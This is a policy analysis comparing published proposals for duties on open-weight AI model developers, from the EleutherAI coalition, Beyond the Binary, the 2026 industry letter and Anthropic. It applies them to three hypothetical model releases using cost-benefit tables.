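Legislators who want to keep only the duties whose benefits justify the burden can choose among several published proposals. The four main ones differ on what should trigger a duty: commercial use, evidence about a model's safety, harm that has already happened, or the size of the developer and its training runs.

### Duties that depend on commercial use

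In July 2023, six organisations, including EleutherAI, GitHub and Hugging Face, asked the EU to soften Article 28b of Parliament's draft AI Act, which would have placed the same heavy duties on every foundation model provider. They made their case in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. EleutherAI is a nonprofit that publishes models together with their training data.

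Under their plan, every provider would assess its model's risks, check its data, write technical documentation and follow the transparency rules for generative models. The remaining duties, such as running a quality management system and keeping records for ten years, would apply only to models that developers offer commercially or that exceed a threshold set by the AI Office. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), a summary by another signatory, shows that they did not want a full exemption for open models.

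The six organisations argued that the heavier duties assume the provider is a company. A quality management system needs a finished product as its goal and staff who know both the law and the technology. Volunteers usually train models on borrowed computers, so they cannot measure the energy used. A loose collaboration may have nobody to keep its records for ten years. EleutherAI itself was not a legal entity for nearly three years. The organisations also objected to compulsory outside auditors, although the risk-assessment clause they wanted to keep called for independent experts.

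Mozilla's *Openness and AI* supports much of the paper but doubts that commercial intent is a good trigger for obligations. Under an open licence, anyone can put a model to commercial use, whatever its developer intended. It is also hard to decide what counts as commercial, for example when a volunteer with a day job accepts some money for maintaining an open component. Mozilla thinks a revenue threshold that allows exceptions might work better.

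The objection is stronger for dangerous abilities, because a model that helps someone design a virus is just as dangerous if a charity published it. The coalition's second trigger, the threshold, could deal with this, but the coalition gave no figure for it. Commercial use is a sensible criterion for requiring record-keeping and quality systems, which cost money and need staff, but for safety testing it has the same fault as the revenue tests in American state laws.

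### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety limit but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank shares health data. Others could experiment with the model in a "sandbox" without receiving the weights. If none of these levels of access was safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

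One argument for a minimal set of duties is that developers currently apply very different standards to similar models. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. Two months later, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons skills, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common standard for checking.

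The proposal's biggest weakness is that it contains no such standard either. AI safety institutes would have to set the limits, and experts may not agree on them. The researchers describe two reports on AI and biology, from RAND and the US National Academies, that convey very different levels of urgency, partly because they covered different kinds of tools.

Restricted downloads also become less secure as more people get them. If each of n laboratories has a probability p of leaking the weights in a given year, the probability of at least one leak is

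1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each laboratory has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, sharing them with 50 laboratories gives a 5% chance of a leak, and sharing them with 2,000 gives an 86% chance. Meta tried a scheme like this with its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and the weights were widely available online in about a week. The middle tier therefore suits a small group of researchers. It does little for a hospital or a start-up, and the EU would not count it as an open release because recipients could not pass the model on.

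### The industry letter

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, which Microsoft published on its website. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, had signed it. Google and OpenAI joined within days, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes how this left Anthropic as the only big closed-model developer that hadn't signed.

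The signatories argue that businesses can save money by using small specialised models for routine tasks, and can keep control of what they build instead of depending on one supplier. They also see a safety benefit, because a society that relies on a few closed models is more vulnerable if one of them fails. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

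The letter places no duties on providers. Its call for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" concerns companies that unlawfully copy the abilities of closed models, not models that could help someone build a weapon. Espinel (2026), who heads the Business Software Alliance, similarly asks for shared evaluation frameworks and tools for testing models by attacking them.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter and wrote that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". Nvidia sells the chips that run both kinds, so it has a commercial interest in this. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, calls the letter content-free and thinks many signatories simply want the models they depend on to be cheap. He may be right about their motives,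 but that does not make their arguments wrong.

A more serious objection is that a government that waits for demonstrated harm cannot recall the model that caused it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the best case for waiting anyway. It predicts that the first attacks will be small, because AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The public would then demand action, and safety advocates would not have wasted their influence on a fight they were bound to lose. It concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack as a warning.

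Even if the warning came, a ban would stop only later releases. Attackers would still have the model they had just used successfully, along with any slightly better one published in the meantime. Waiting for a warning is reasonable for fraud and much ordinary hacking, where losses are limited and defenders can adapt, but it is too risky for biological attacks.

### Testing every sufficiently capable model

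Three days after the letter appeared, Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position. He opposes banning American companies from using Chinese models because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the people he fears. He would rather keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation of American models, and require every sufficiently capable model to be tested for safety before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and the model's tendency to misbehave.

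Amodei disputes the signatories' claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants tests to settle such questions, including whether open models are riskier and whether new training methods can make them safer. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation.

He does not say how capable is "sufficiently capable", but a month earlier Anthropic (2026) had proposed figures in a policy framework for governments. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to:

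- test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse;
- publish a safety framework, test results for each major release, and a risk report every six months;
- hire an independent evaluator;
- protect their weights and report serious incidents within 15 days.

A government agency could fine developers or stop them from deploying further models, perhaps only with a court's approval.

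David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to shut out competitors. He says only Anthropic could easily comply with the rules it wants (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argues more mildly that the largest companies already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's position defensible in principle, though convenient for a well-funded laboratory.

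The framework's figures resolve much of this because they exempt start-ups and universities. But, like the states' revenue thresholds, they also exempt any company that publishes a very capable model cheaply. If Anthropic dropped the financial threshold to close this gap, Sacks's complaint would become stronger. Public funding for small developers' testing would be better, since a legislature could then base the duty on the model alone.

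Amodei supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but Astral Codex Ten reports that the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. If these models can't pass the tests, compulsory testing could stop most leading open releases. Amodei does not explain in his post what should happen to a model that fails.

### Where the proposals agree

| | EleutherAI and others | *Beyond the Binary* | Microsoft and other signatories | Anthropic | Agreement |
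|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Every provider, with more for some | Developers of advanced open models | Nobody | Large developers | None |
| Threshold for the heaviest duties | Commercial use, or a limit set later | Safety limits set later | None | 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | None |
| Assess risks before release | Yes | Yes | No duty | Yes | Three of four |
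| Compulsory outside evaluation | Objects to the cost | Common standards, with public institutes in the lead | No duty | Yes | Partial |
| Stop a dangerous release | Not proposed | Yes | Warns against premature restrictions | Yes | Two of four |
| Public support for evaluation | Not proposed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three of four |
| Spare weaker models the heaviest duties | Yes, if not commercial | Yes | Yes | Yes | All four |
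| Ban open weights as a category | No | No | No | No | All four |

The letter's signatories are less united against testing than they appear in the table. OpenAI signed it but also wants safety requirements for the few well-resourced frontier laboratories, as long as the requirements do not become "open-weights policy by another name". Google also signed, but Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, wants a standards body to test all frontier models, open or closed, up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and could later become compulsory.

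The real dispute is therefore about where testing begins, who pays for it and what happens when a model fails.

### Three releases

Three hypothetical releases show how much the choice of trigger matters. A university in Estonia trains the first, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 4 trillion tokens, mainly to improve on existing models' Estonian. A Canadian software company trains the second, which has 40 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens that include a lot of code. An American company trains the third, which has 150 billion active parameters, on 40 trillion tokens and then puts it through a long period of further training. This third model would be the strongest that anyone can download.

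All three have open licences and are available in the EU. The usual formula gives the training compute for the first two. For the third, it gives 3.6 × 10²⁵, and the later training raises the total to 5 × 10²⁵.

| | University | Software company | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip time at DeepSeek's rates | $280,000 | $8 million | $83 million |
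| Yearly AI revenue and research spending | No revenue; small grants | $60 million; $20 million | $200 million; $600 million |
| EU AI Act | Copyright policy, training summary | The same, unless the Commission designates the model | Every duty, including those for systemic risk |
| California, New York and Illinois | None | None | None |
| EleutherAI and others | Risk assessment, data checks, documentation, transparency | Everything in Article 28b | Everything in Article 28b |
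| *Beyond the Binary* | Risk assessment, then probably open release | Risk assessment; release depends on the result | The same, with restricted access or no release as possible outcomes |
| Microsoft and other signatories | None | None | None |
| Anthropic's June framework | None | None | None |
| Anthropic's July position | None | Tests, if the model is "sufficiently capable" | Tests before release |

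The open-source groups' proposal would give the university more work than the law the EU eventually passed. The frontier developer has no duties under Anthropic's June framework because it falls below both financial thresholds. It is also below the states' limit of 10²⁶ operations. The White House has guidelines for voluntary reviews of frontier models, but Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) cites reports that the guidelines do not apply to open weights. The developer might therefore have no duty to test its model if it kept the model out of Europe.

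### The university's model

| Duty | Does it serve its aim? | Would a lighter duty do? | Is it worth the burden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Hardly; links are enough for public datasets | Yes |
| Full technical documentation | Yes | Yes, a short list of the tests the team ran and skipped | Only the short list |
| Full tests for weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control | Barely, since stronger models are already available | Yes, a comparison with published scores | No |

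If the EU dropped the training summary, Estonian newspapers could not easily find out whether the university had used their articles, and people who build on the model would not learn which other models had generated some of its data. Writing the summary would take one researcher at the university perhaps two weeks, which would rarely stop a release unless the team had kept no records.

Full safety tests, by contrast, would cost about $440,000 in labour alone, more than one and a half times the cost of the chips. Most universities would not publish, and Estonian speakers would lose a model that no large company has much reason to make. The public would gain almost nothing because criminals can already download better models.

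A small model can still be dangerous if its developer trains it on unusual data, such as a large collection of virology experiments. The university should have to state whether it deliberately included such material. The statement takes one sentence, and the university should need to test the model properly only if the answer is yes.

Keeping documentation for ten years, which worried volunteers in 2023, is also easier than it sounds. A group can deposit its records with a library or a public repository when it releases the model, so they remain available even if the group disbands.

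### The software company's model

The Canadian model is harder to judge because current law treats it much like the university's. Suppose the best open model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, the best closed model completes 70%, and the Canadian model completes 58% because skill at writing software carries over to breaking it. Under DeepSeek's tiers it would be in L2, but the EU does not require the company to run the test that would show this.

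| Duty | Does it serve its aim? | Would a lighter duty do? | Is it worth the burden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Quality management system | Slightly; it does not change what downloaders can do | Yes, publishing test results | No |
| Quick comparison with published scores in each area of danger | Yes | No | Yes, at about $27,000 |
| Full test, including hostile retraining, where the model beats the best open one | Yes | No | Yes, at about $110,000 |

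The estimate for the quick comparison is based on two specialists working for ten days each. The comparison uses about 0.3% of the chip time, and most companies would have nothing further to do. This company would then need a full test only for hacking, which adds about 1.4%. With four testers working for 20 days, the whole procedure would delay the release by about six weeks.

Without the comparison, downloaders would be the first to discover the model's hacking skill, and the release would raise the baseline for the next developer.

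If the full test goes badly, the company has to keep the weights private or weaken the model. Small firms that want to check their code on their own machines would then lose a useful tool, or have a weaker one that finds fewer of the faults attackers might exploit. A hosted service would help some of them, but not those whose contracts forbid sending code to an outside company. This loss is large enough that a better score than the best open model should only trigger the full test, not block a release. The test may well show that ordinary defences still stop the attacks.

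The comparison depends on public reference scores. The industry letter proposes no duties, but it is helpful here because its signatories want governments to pay for shared evaluation tools, among other things.

### The strongest model available for download

The American developer's open licence does not exempt it from any of the EU's duties, as Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns. The table gives an assessment of the most important of these duties and of several from the proposals.

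| Duty | Does it serve its aim? | Would a lighter duty do? | Is it worth the burden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model without safeguards and after hostile retraining | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have outsiders check the results | Yes, if they finish before publication | A public laboratory could do it | Yes |
| Wait up to 30 days after submitting the results | Yes, if somebody reads them | Perhaps 20 working days | Yes, with a firm deadline for the authority |
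| Guard the weights | Yes, until publication | No | Yes, until then |
| Accept and pass on reports of incidents | Partly | No | Yes |
| Publish a risk report every six months | Partly; new training methods can make old weights more dangerous | Yes, a yearly update | Only the yearly update |
| Watch users or shut down copies | No | Not relevant | No |

Even if the tests cost three times as much as the specialists' labour, the total would be about $1.3 million, or 1.6% of the cost of the chip time, so cost is not a major obstacle.

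A law for open models should require testing before release, in line with Amodei's July position. Under Anthropic's framework, independent evaluators would review a developer's latest risk report, and these reports come out every six months, so an evaluator could finish months after the weights went online. That delay is tolerable for a hosted model because its developer can still restrict it. The framework would also allow the agency to order limits on access to models already in use, which would be impossible for open models. The AI Kill Switch Act proposed by American lawmakers avoids this mistake because, according to thezvi, it would apply only to hosted copies.

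If legislators dropped the testing duty, people outside the company might not know how capable the model was at biology until anyone could use it. Finding a dangerous capability at that point would be of little use, except as a warning to defenders. Of the three releases, this is the only one where a mistake could permanently increase what the public can do in several dangerous fields at once.

If the model passes, keeping the duty means users get it a few weeks later. A 30-day wait would lengthen the gap of four to seven months in computer security by between a seventh and a quarter. This would noticeably disadvantage companies that compete with the closed laboratories, and the delay could be longer if the authority asked for more time whenever it was busy.

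If the model fails, people can still use the previous best open model, but they do not get the new one. The loss would be greatest in countries whose institutions cannot rely on a foreign hosted service. Researchers could still study the new model in a sandbox, or a few dozen laboratories could receive its weights under strict conditions.

Governments could make up for some of the lost access by encouraging safer releases. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting leading American laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The schedule might pressure evaluators to approve a model on time, so a laboratory should be able to substitute a weaker model without losing its protection.

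A failed test also need not keep the weights private forever. Software companies may fix the faults that the model could exploit, and other developers may publish models that are just as capable. A refusal could therefore expire after a year unless the authority renewed it on fresh evidence. The developer would have to pay for another test, but it could publish the weights if the outcome changed.
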